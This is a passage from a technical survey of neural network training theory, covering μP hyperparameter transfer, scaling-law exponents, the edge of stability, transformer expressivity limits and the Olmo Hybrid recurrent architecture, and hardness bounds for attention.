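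*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a broader class than deep linear networks. A deep linear network is a chain in which each matrix receives one input from the matrix before it, while a tree tensor network allows several branches to meet at a node. The node's output is linear in each input separately but not in all of them together, like the product $xy$.

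This is enough for the weights to represent exactly any logical formula in which each variable appears at most once. If we write "false" as the pair (1, 0) and "true" as (0, 1), a node with two inputs can store the truth table of AND in eight numbers, which solves the problem of the key and the door. We can build larger formulas by connecting such nodes, and computing an output takes polynomial time.

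Some of these formulas are hard to learn. A parity function, for example, is true when an odd number of inputs in some unknown subset are true. A theorem by Kearns implies that no method that uses only averages over the data, such as gradient descent on the full data set, can learn every parity function in polynomial time. Ordinary neural networks have the same problem, since they can also represent parity.

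Neither of the simpler models can be used to study this difficulty. Deep linear networks can't represent parity. A kernel method computes each prediction as a sum over its training examples, so if it needs exponentially many examples to learn a function, it also needs exponential time to evaluate that function. So no function can be easy to compute but hard to learn in that model.

Furman and colleagues proved that every local minimum in a tree tensor network is global if the network can represent the target exactly and its weights have the smallest possible sum of squares among all settings that give the same function. Under these conditions, a poor local minimum can't explain a failure of gradient descent on parity. Training with very small steps preserves the condition on the weights if they meet it at the start. The proof assistant Lean checked this theorem and a second one, which shows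 that training can stall only where the network uses less than its full capacity.

The difficulty may instead come from extremely flat regions. For parity on $n$ inputs, Furman and colleagues examined a point where every entry in the network is ½. The slope is zero there, and moving a small distance $r$ away lowers the loss by at most a constant times $r^{n/2+1}$. With 64 inputs and $r = 0.1$, this factor is $10^{-33}$. A path to lower loss exists, but gradient descent would take extremely long to find it.

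This result describes only the area around one point and doesn't establish whether training usually passes near it. The theorem about minima also assumes squared error averaged over all possible inputs, and Furman and colleagues show that poor local minima can appear when the theorem's conditions are relaxed. The main limitation is that there is no counterpart yet to the formula for $a(t)$, so although we know a good deal about the shape of the loss in tree tensor networks, we can't calculate the course of training.

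### Infinite depth

Theorists also study the limit of infinite depth. In a residual network, such as a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. This total would grow without bound as the number of layers increases, so theorists shrink each layer's contribution.

If each layer's contribution is divided by the number of layers, the running total changes smoothly from layer to layer, like the solution of a differential equation. If it is divided only by the square root of that number, the total moves more like a particle in a random walk. With 100 layers, a contribution of size 1 shrinks to 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A hundred contributions of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all point the same way, and a hundred of 0.1 typically add up to about 1 if their directions are random.

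Simon and colleagues report that transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, and that it is not yet clear which matters more. The result can also depend on how quantities grow relative to each other, such as width and depth in networks without a running total. To explain scaling laws, the theory must also let the amount of data grow, because an infinitely large network can fit any fixed data set perfectly.

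### The Discretization Hypothesis

All this work is useful for real networks only if they resemble infinite ones. Many theorists believe they do, and Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a computer approximates the motion of three bodies by calculating it in small steps. Adding neurons or layers should bring the network closer to its infinite limit, just as smaller steps bring the calculation closer to the true motion. Using a finite network would then save memory and computation but usually make the results worse.

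Refuting the hypothesis would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that cannot be achieved any other way. An example would be evidence that networks of moderate width beat wider ones on many tasks, even after careful tuning, and that no change to the wider networks makes up the difference.

Arora and colleagues concluded from the gap of 5 to 6 points that "finite width has its benefits", because their kernels correspond exactly to infinitely wide networks. But these kernels describe only the lazy limit. Infinitely wide networks also learn features in rich training, so the gap may come from the choice of limit rather than from finite width.

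A finite learning rate is another possible counterexample. Large steps tend to steer training away from sharply curved parts of the loss, which sometimes improves results on new data. Theorists have partly reproduced this effect by adding a penalty on curvature to training with infinitely small steps. If the penalty works in general, the benefit doesn't require large steps, and a finite learning rate is not a counterexample.

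The hypothesis is difficult to test because nobody has yet stated it precisely. Theorists can choose among several limits of width and depth, so they can attribute almost any advantage of finite networks to a badly chosen limit. A stricter version would have to name one limit in advance and predict how fast networks approach it as they grow.

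## Can a partial theory guide training at full scale?

If finite networks approximate an infinite one, a small network and a large one approximate the same object, so settings that suit the small one should also suit the large one. Developers have to choose many hyperparameters before training, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and they can't afford to train a very large model dozens of times to find the best values. They would rather tune a small model and reuse its settings for the large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer.

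In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate changes with width, so a rate tuned on a small model can ruin the training of a large one. Maximal update parameterization, or μP, corrects for this. Its central rule takes only a few lines to derive.

### Why the learning rate must fall with width

A hidden neuron in a network of width $n$ computes a sum $z = \sum_j w_j h_j$ over $n$ inputs. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, however large or small the gradient is. The gradient for $w_j$ is proportional to $h_j$. If a step should raise $z$, the weights on positive inputs go up and the weights on negative inputs go down, so all $n$ changes push the sum in the same direction:

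$$\Delta z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta w_j\,h_j \approx \eta \sum_{j=1}^{n} |h_j| \approx \eta\,n,$$

if the inputs have a size of about 1. To keep this change the same at every width, $\eta$ must fall as $1/n$.

Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 works well at width 256, where one step changes the sum by about 2.6. At width 8,192, the same rate would change it by about 82. The network is 32 times as wide, so keeping the change at 2.6 requires a rate of 0.01/32, or about 0.0003.

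The rule doesn't apply to every layer. The embedding layer stores $n$ numbers for each token and looks them up without summing across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. With one rate for all layers, a developer must choose between hidden layers that change too much and embeddings that hardly learn. μP gives each type of layer its own rule. It also makes the starting weights of the output layer smaller, and it divides the products of queries and keys in attention by their length $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$, because queries and keys become correlated during training and the $d$ terms in each product then mostly add up instead of partly cancelling. As the width grows, a network with these rules approaches the rich limit, in which features change.

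### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested the idea. In a simple image classifier with the standard setup, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

The larger tests used language models. Settings tuned on a network with 13 million parameters gave BERT-large, which has 350 million, a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an already well-tuned version. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge. The whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, tuning a model with 40 million took 7% as much compute as training the large one, and the validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for the original settings. The GPT-3 comparison is less well controlled because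 the run with the original settings mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and the μP run needed higher-precision arithmetic to stop it from diverging.

Some settings did not transfer. The right amount of regularisation depends on how much data there is as well as on model size, and the best spread of starting weights changed with depth.

It is also unclear why transfer is useful at all. The small model has to be wide enough that its best learning rate matches the large model's, but its loss must still be clearly worse, or the large model would be unnecessary. The best settings must therefore converge much faster than the loss as width grows. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few summary statistics, which largely determine the best settings, stabilise quickly under μP. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that the first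 formal proof of transfer across width covers only deep linear networks.

Later work extended the method to depth. *Don't be lazy* (2025) compared the two ways of shrinking each layer's contribution in a deep transformer. Dividing by the number of layers took 11.8% less computation than μP alone to reach the same loss in a network with 32 layers, and 34.4% less in one with 179. Dividing by the square root of the number of layers took 19.6% and 23.7% more. The limit in which the running total changes smoothly was therefore the better guide, at least in these transformers.

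Theory also relates the learning rate to the batch size, the number of examples per step. If we treat the random choice of examples as noise in a continuous process, plain stochastic gradient descent follows nearly the same path when the learning rate and batch size grow by the same factor. For optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs a rate twice as high.

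### Where transfer fails

The derivation of μP assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows, and that weight changes and inputs stay aligned throughout training. Neither is true in practice. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, investigated why μP works anyway. They started from a standard setup whose single learning rate already falls as $1/n$. This setup differs from μP in four ways, and they trained language models of up to about a billion parameters with all 16 combinations of those differences.

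Almost all of μP's advantage over the standard setup came from the embedding layer's learning rate. When that rate no longer fell with width, the standard setup did about as well as full μP. Slowing the embedding layer down in μP made training unstable again. This was surprising, since a layer that learns too slowly should delay training without disrupting it. The evidence comes from only one run of each configuration, on a single data set.

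Kalra and Barkeshli also measured whether a slightly wrong learning rate does more or less harm as the model grows. With a fixed number of steps it did less harm, which makes transfer safer at larger scale. But developers usually increase the data along with the model. When the researchers did the same, this advantage largely disappeared with strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. A likely reason is that the number of steps then grows as the square of the width, while the theory assumes it stays fixed.

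Weight decay complicates transfer further, because in the common optimiser AdamW the shrinkage per step is the learning rate times a constant. Cutting the rate to a thirty-second therefore cuts the shrinkage by the same factor. For models with a billion parameters, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found good transfer only if the shrinkage stayed the same at every width. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) accordingly proposes transferring an effective learning rate that combines the learning rate and weight decay. However, Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without weight decay in their most stable setups.

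The most direct challenge came from *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory paper that compared μP with a formula fitted to experiments. The team trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and found that the best single learning rate falls as $N^{-0.22}D^{-0.35}$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted rate gave better results than μP for both. After a final phase on high-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on the MMLU test with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP.

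Zhou and colleagues traced this partly to a change in how developers build transformers. Many now normalise queries and keys before multiplying them, which stops the products from growing with width. When Zhou and colleagues left the normalisation out of the calculation, the growth that μP was designed to prevent came back. They also found that separate learning rates for different layers, including the embedding layer, brought no noticeable gain, which conflicts with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The two groups used different architectures, so it is unclear how general either finding is.

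It is hard to say how widely developers use μP. Imbue, a company that supports the work of Simon and colleagues, writes in a 2026 blog post that production-scale training of language models now uses it, but names no developer. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a blog post from the time of the first experiments, says that OpenAI researchers took part in them. More recently, researchers at the MBZUAI university's foundation model institute and the chip company Cerebras worked on Chickering, Wang and colleagues' *GQA-µP* (2026). It derives the rules for a memory-saving form of attention in which several queries share the same keys and values. Every change to the architecture can require a new derivation like this one, which is a practical weakness of the method.

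### Scaling laws

Hyperparameter transfer helps developers train a large model well, but it doesn't tell them how good the model will be. For that they use scaling laws, which researchers discovered by measurement. Within a family of similar networks, the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation. For $P$ training tokens, the law has the form

$$L(P) = L_\infty + A\,P^{-\alpha},$$

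where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much more data buys. If it is 0.141, halving the excess over $L_\infty$ takes about 136 times as much data.

Theorists have proposed several explanations for why loss falls as a power law. One is that if the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as $P^{-1/d}$, where $P$ is the number of examples. Another is that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge, starting with the most frequently useful. If the usefulness of the $k$-th piece falls as $k^{-(1+a)}$, a network that has learned the first $K$ pieces has a remaining loss proportional to $K^{-a}$. A third attributes the power law to the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Power laws also appear in networks trained on random walks, where the data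 have no obvious power-law structure. Since so many mechanisms produce the same kind of curve, we can't identify the mechanism from the shape of the curve alone, and predicting the exponent is a harder test of a theory.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict it from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them. They found that it falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. An estimate of this correlation from $P$ tokens has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, so a network can only detect correlations up to the distance $n^*$ at which the two are equal:

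$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto P^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second property is how much the preceding text helps predict the next token. After $n$ tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. If the network makes good use of all the context up to $n^*$, its excess loss is therefore proportional to $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

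For TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the excess loss by a fifth. The table compares the predicted exponents for TinyStories and a collection of Wikipedia articles with those measured in trained transformers. The measured ranges are 95% intervals, the first based on only the five smallest amounts of data and the second on 12 amounts for TinyStories and 8 for Wikipedia.

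| Text | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Predicted exponent | Measured, least data | Measured, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 |
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 |

The formula matches the measured losses well, even though it was not fitted to them. For TinyStories, the match gets worse as the dataset grows, which the theory predicts once the usable context approaches the network's maximum context length.

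The prediction still depends partly on training, however, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained language models. Counting can't give $\gamma$ directly, since almost every long sequence of words occurs only once. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The formula also gives only the exponent for data, not the constant $A$ or the effect of model size. The usable context in the experiments reached a few tens of tokens, whereas current models read contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. Simon and colleagues count the work as progress, but say that no theory can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

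### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns the path that training takes. In the linear regression with two data points, the loss $5w^2 - 14w + 10$ has a curvature, or second derivative, of 10. A gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - 10\eta$, which is why a learning rate of 0.05 halves it. With 0.25 the factor is −1.5, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than before. In general, gradient descent on a parabola with curvature $s$ converges only if

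$$|1 - \eta s| < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s < 2/\eta.$$

The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the most strongly curved direction. When gradient descent uses the full data set at every step, the sharpness usually rises at first and then stays at or just above $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, it levels off near 200. On a parabola, gradient descent diverges when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, but the network's loss keeps falling over the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability.

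Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising around $2/\eta$. In a simple model, the loss is a valley $\tfrac12 s(\theta)x^2$, where $x$ is the position across the valley and the sharpness $s$ depends on the position $\theta$ along it. Once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$, $x$ jumps from side to side in growing steps. But the slope along the valley is $\tfrac12 s'(\theta)x^2$, so larger jumps push $\theta$ more strongly towards places where the valley is flatter. The sharpness then falls below $2/\eta$, the jumps shrink, and the sharpness can rise again.

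Averaging out the jumps leaves a smooth path that follows the slope of the loss plus a penalty on curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, these calculations closely match the whole course of training in realistic networks, for several optimisers. But they require the full data set at every step, while developers of large models use a small batch each time. Theorists also have no quantitative explanation for why the sharpness rises in ordinary networks, though they have proved that it does in deep linear ones.

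### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. In their analogy with physical mechanics, gradients move a network's weights through the space of possible settings as forces move objects through space. They present five lines of evidence: models that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of individual hyperparameters, and behaviour that very different networks share.

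Different neural networks can behave in similar ways. For example, some image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models. This suggests that much of what a network learns reflects its data, so a theory that works for one network may work for many. However, recent work shows that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

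They want the theory to meet seven requirements:

- fundamental: it starts from the equations of training
- mathematical: it makes precise quantitative statements
- predictive: simple experiments can check it
- comprehensive: it covers training, internal representations and final weights together
- intuitive: it offers insight instead of technical complexity
- useful: it helps engineers, for example by reducing the need for tuning
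- humble: it is explicit about where it stops working

No existing result meets all seven criteria. μP is mathematical and useful, but its assumptions fail in ordinary training and it doesn't describe what a network learns. Scaling laws predict losses well, but nobody has yet derived them from the equations of training. The analysis of the edge of stability comes closest to being fundamental but has had less practical effect.

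Many researchers doubt that such a theory will arrive, because decades of searching haven't produced one. Simon and colleagues reply that major sciences usually took decades to develop, and that the most interesting systems are recent. They add that experiments are now cheap and fast, and that researchers have joined from physics, neuroscience and other fields. These are reasons to expect faster progress, but they don't show that the search will succeed. Over the past decade, theory became much more sophisticated but had little effect on how developers train language models.

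Another common doubt is that theorists study objects far too primitive to explain a large language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of the whole model is a long way off, but argue that theories of the parts are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, hyperparameter rules, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Scaling laws are weak support for theory because they came from measurement. The hyperparameter rules are better support, but the core of μP needs only the short calculation about a sum of $n$ terms, and Zhou and colleagues did better with a fitted curve. So far the successes support the more modest claim that theory can explain some important quantities in training.

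Some critics say the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think it needs both. The work of Cagnetta and colleagues supports this view, because their exponent depends on the statistics of text but holds only for networks that quickly learn to use the available context.

Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would leave much unexplained, because it deals with averages and totals, such as the loss or the sharpness, and not with the procedure that a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues leave that task to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and circuits inside trained networks, and compare the two fields to physics and biology.

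## What expressive power do architectures give up to train in parallel?

Scaling laws relate more data to lower loss, so developers want to train on trillions of tokens. That is only practical if a graphics processor can work on many tokens at once. Transformers make this easy because each layer needs only the results of the layer below it, so it can process all positions together. A transformer with 32 layers therefore processes a training text of 8,000 tokens in 32 rounds. Classical recurrent networks, which were common before transformers, read one token at a time and update an internal state after each, so they need 8,000 rounds for the same text, however many processors are available.

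The speed has a price. A transformer performs only a few steps in sequence, and some problems seem to need many.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same depth for inputs of every length. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, and a gate may test whether at least some number of its inputs are true. In NC1 each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of steps. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

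In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers that compute with short numbers can solve only problems in TC0. A layer mostly multiplies and adds these numbers, which counting gates can do in a fixed number of steps, so a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal attributed this limit to the transformer's highly parallel design. They also predicted, but did not prove, that any other architecture trained at massive scale, including future ones, will probably have a similar limit.

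The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the text gets longer, and that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. The assumption about precision matters little, since *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with far more precision than any practical network uses. But to conclude that a transformer can't solve some problem in NC1, we also need to know the problem lies outside TC0. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains such problems, but *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, April 2026) still lists this as an unproved conjecture.

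### A ball under five cups

The standard example is the shell game. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 3 and 5. The ball moves to position 2, then 5, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 3. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends at 2, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to locate the ball. Attention computes weighted averages over the earlier tokens, and nobody knows how a fixed number of these averages could track the ball through an arbitrarily long sequence of swaps.

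Following a program that keeps reassigning five variables is the same problem, and so is following a chess game in some notations. Merrill and colleagues call such problems state tracking. The five-cup version is NC1-complete, so a fixed-depth solution would put every problem in NC1 into TC0. But fixed depth is enough for three or four cups.

The theorem concerns games of unlimited length, so it doesn't show that a network with 32 layers must fail at a game of realistic length. We can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of the cups, then combine pairs of rearrangements, and so on, which reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. A transformer could in principle do one round per layer, though training may or may not find such a solution.

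### Writing out the intermediate steps

A language model can overcome the limit by writing down the ball's position after every swap. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model runs through all its layers again for every token. To follow a swap, it then needs only the last written position and the next swap, however long the game is. These written steps are called chain of thought, and with enough of them a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Blank tokens add room for parallel work but carry no intermediate results forward, and transformers with a polynomial number of them can still solve only problems in TC0.

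A model can still train in parallel on such written steps if they are already in the training text, but it has to generate them one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time gets 1,000 steps in a row right only 37% of the time.

Reinforcement learning on long answers takes a lot of compute for the same reason, since the model must generate the answers it learns from. Merrill and colleagues projected the compute needed for Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. Producing 1.7 million answers would take about 340 GPU-hours at 1,000 tokens each and 74,000 GPU-hours at 32,000 tokens each. Answers 32 times as long would need about 220 times as many GPU-hours, partly because the stored keys and values of a longer text take up more memory.

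### Recurrent layers that train in parallel

Olmo Hybrid is a version of Olmo 3 that does some of the sequential work inside the network. In three out of every four layers, Olmo 3 uses attention over only the most recent 4,096 tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaces this with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The fourth layer keeps ordinary attention.

Each part of a recurrent layer stores a table of numbers $S$, its state, and updates it at every token $t$:

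$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t.$$

As in attention, the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from the token. The last term of the update stores the value under the key, and multiplying the state by a query retrieves what is stored under similar keys. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. The bracket changes only the part of the state in the direction of the key, which has length 1. It erases this part if $\beta_t$ is ½ and reverses its sign if $\beta_t$ is close to 1.

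Reversing the sign makes swaps possible. For example, if the state has one row, (3, 7), with no fading and nothing new to store, the bracket with key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta_t = 1$ turns the row into (7, 3). Earlier versions of Gated DeltaNet lack the factor 2, so the same update gives (5, 5) and loses the order of the numbers. For the shell game, the row has five entries, with a 1 at the ball's position, and each swap uses a key that is non-zero only at the two cups being swapped. In the actual layer, $\beta_t$ stays below 1 but can get as close to it as necessary.

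This layer can process tokens in parallel during training because each new state is a linear function of the old one. Two successive updates therefore combine into a single update of the same form, so the processor can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, just as we combined swaps. A classical recurrent network has to process tokens one by one because it applies a non-linear function after every step.

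Recurrent layers are weak at recall. Suppose a model reads a list of $m$ random bits and must then output the bit at some position. A state of fixed size can't distinguish all $2^m$ possible lists once $m$ is large enough, so the layer must lose some of the information. This argument doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. Attention avoids the problem by storing a key and a value for every token, but this takes more memory. At 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in the Olmo 3 configuration stores 512 megabytes, compared with about 1 megabyte for a recurrent layer at any length.

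### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues combined the two difficulties in a task called state-based recall. The input contains a list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a long series of swaps of the pointers. The answer is the bit at the first pointer after the swaps. A hybrid can track the swaps with recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention, or it can look up all five bits first and then apply the swaps to them. A recurrent network can't store the list once it is long enough, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer can't track swap sequences of every length.

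With enough blank tokens, the hybrid can also solve every problem in NC1, including finding the value of any logical formula whose inputs are known. Barrington proved in 1986 that any NC1 problem can be turned into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. The attention layers can do this conversion, and the recurrent layers can do the rearranging.

Small models trained on short pieces of code behaved much as the theory suggests. The recurrent network and the hybrid tracked variables almost perfectly at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. On recall, the recurrent network dropped to 68% with 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%. Only the hybrid stayed accurate on the combined task. Without the factor 2, its accuracy fell to 36% on tracking and 57% on the combined task with 128 swaps. The theorem doesn't fully explain the transformer's failure, because 128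 swaps need only seven rounds of pairing. The failure suggests that the transformer didn't learn the shortcut in training, even where a deep enough network could have used it.

### The comparison at 7 billion parameters

Text contains much besides shuffled variables, so it was unclear whether the hybrid would be a better language model. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, as many as Olmo 3. They removed 2 of the 32 heads (parallel units) in each layer to keep the model's size and speed close to Olmo 3's. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3.

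Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy on the MMLU test with 49% fewer training tokens and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table shows percentage scores after the main training and after mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data. The last four tests were not used to develop Olmo 3.

| Test | Olmo 3, main | Hybrid, main | Olmo 3, mid | Hybrid, mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
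| Coding | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| LBPP, coding | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

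The hybrid's gains are largest on knowledge. On the held-out coding and mathematics tests, it did worse after the main training and about the same after mid-training. This is surprising because the architecture's theoretical advantage is in evaluating code.

On RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%. But the two models also used different methods to extend their context. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9%, so less than half of the difference comes from the change in layers.

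The advantage didn't carry over to long reasoning. After further training with a recipe developed for Olmo 3, the final hybrid scored 10.1% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 23.5% for the transformer. The hybrid was still ahead on MMLU. Merrill and colleagues suspect the training data need to be adapted to the hybrid, but they haven't tested this.

Olmo Hybrid also used a newer mixture of training data and a different learning-rate schedule from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so the 49% can't be credited to the architecture alone. In smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues kept the data and training settings the same. They trained models at seven sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law with a term $B\,D^{-0.22}$ for $D$ training tokens. The coefficient $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals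 didn't overlap. The coefficients differ by only 12%, but because the exponent is small, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data to make the term equally small. This result depends on giving both architectures the same exponent. When Merrill and colleagues fitted the exponents separately, the uncertainty was too large to compare the coefficients.

### Does expressivity explain the gain?

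Merrill and colleagues suggest why the ability to follow swaps might help with a test like MMLU. Their argument extends the explanation of scaling laws in which a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, here called tasks. They assume that an architecture can express some tasks exactly but not others. For a task it can't express, the model has to memorise many cases instead of learning one short rule, which takes more examples and parameters. Being able to express a task therefore leaves more parameters for other tasks, so even unrelated abilities can improve.

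Suppose a tenth of the tasks are inexpressible and need 16 times as many examples, and the excess loss falls as $D^{-1/2}$. In their formula, each task contributes in proportion to the square root of the examples it needs, so the coefficient rises from 1 to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$. Reaching the same loss then takes $1.3^2 \approx 1.7$ times as much data. The exponent stays the same, which agrees with the measurements, though they were too imprecise to rule out a small change.

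The argument shows how expressivity could improve scaling, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that ordinary text contains enough tasks of this kind. A better test is to compare architectures that differ in expressivity. The next table gives their loss in bits per byte on mathematics, coding and general questions (lower is better). Mamba2 is a recurrent layer that, like attention, is limited to TC0.

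| Architecture | Follows long series of swaps? | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no, if TC0 and NC1 differ | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 | no, if TC0 and NC1 differ | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, without the factor 2 | failed in experiments | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, with the factor 2 | yes | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The Mamba2 hybrid did worse than the others at the largest size, as the theory predicts. But removing the factor 2 made no clear difference to the loss, even though it had ruined variable tracking. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and note that Gated DeltaNet may have other advantages in expressivity even without the factor.

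There are simpler explanations too. Olmo Hybrid trained more stably than Olmo 3, with fewer sudden spikes in its gradients. The table also lists nominal sizes, and the hybrid labelled 760 million actually has 948 million parameters. Only the scaling laws correct for this. The experiments are good evidence that hybrids learn more from the same data, but weak evidence that state tracking is the reason.

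### Lower bounds for exact attention

The hybrid keeps attention in a quarter of its layers, where computation still grows as the square of the text's length. With 100,000 tokens, comparing every query with every key takes 10 billion dot products. The proofs that no algorithm could do much better in general assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis, which was disproved in October 2026.

One proof approach, used in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025), relies on the orthogonal vectors problem. The proof splits the $n$ variables of a logical formula into two halves, each with $N = 2^{n/2}$ possible assignments. It turns each assignment into a list with one entry per clause, 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two lists, one from each half, are orthogonal, meaning they never have a 1 in the same place, exactly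 when the two assignments together satisfy the formula. Checking all pairs takes $N^2 = 2^n$ comparisons. A method that needed only $N^{1.9}$ steps would solve the formula in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps, which the hypothesis rules out for formulas with long enough clauses. Queries and keys can encode such lists, so fast enough attention would also contradict the hypothesis.

A month before the refutation, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) compared the known bounds and found that essentially all depended on this hypothesis. Those bounds include Alman and Song's 2023 bound, which ruled out very accurate approximations, and one from the same year by Duman Keles and colleagues for nearly exact attention. *Training Tensor Attention Efficiently* (2024) relies on the hypothesis for a variant of attention that compares three tokens at a time.

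Haverbeck and colleagues added the strongest bound. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½. They proved that, under the hypothesis, once the queries and keys have about $\log n$ entries of size $\sqrt{\log n}$, no algorithm substantially faster than $n^2$ for $n$ tokens can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs. Preparing the keys and values in advance does not help with later queries either.

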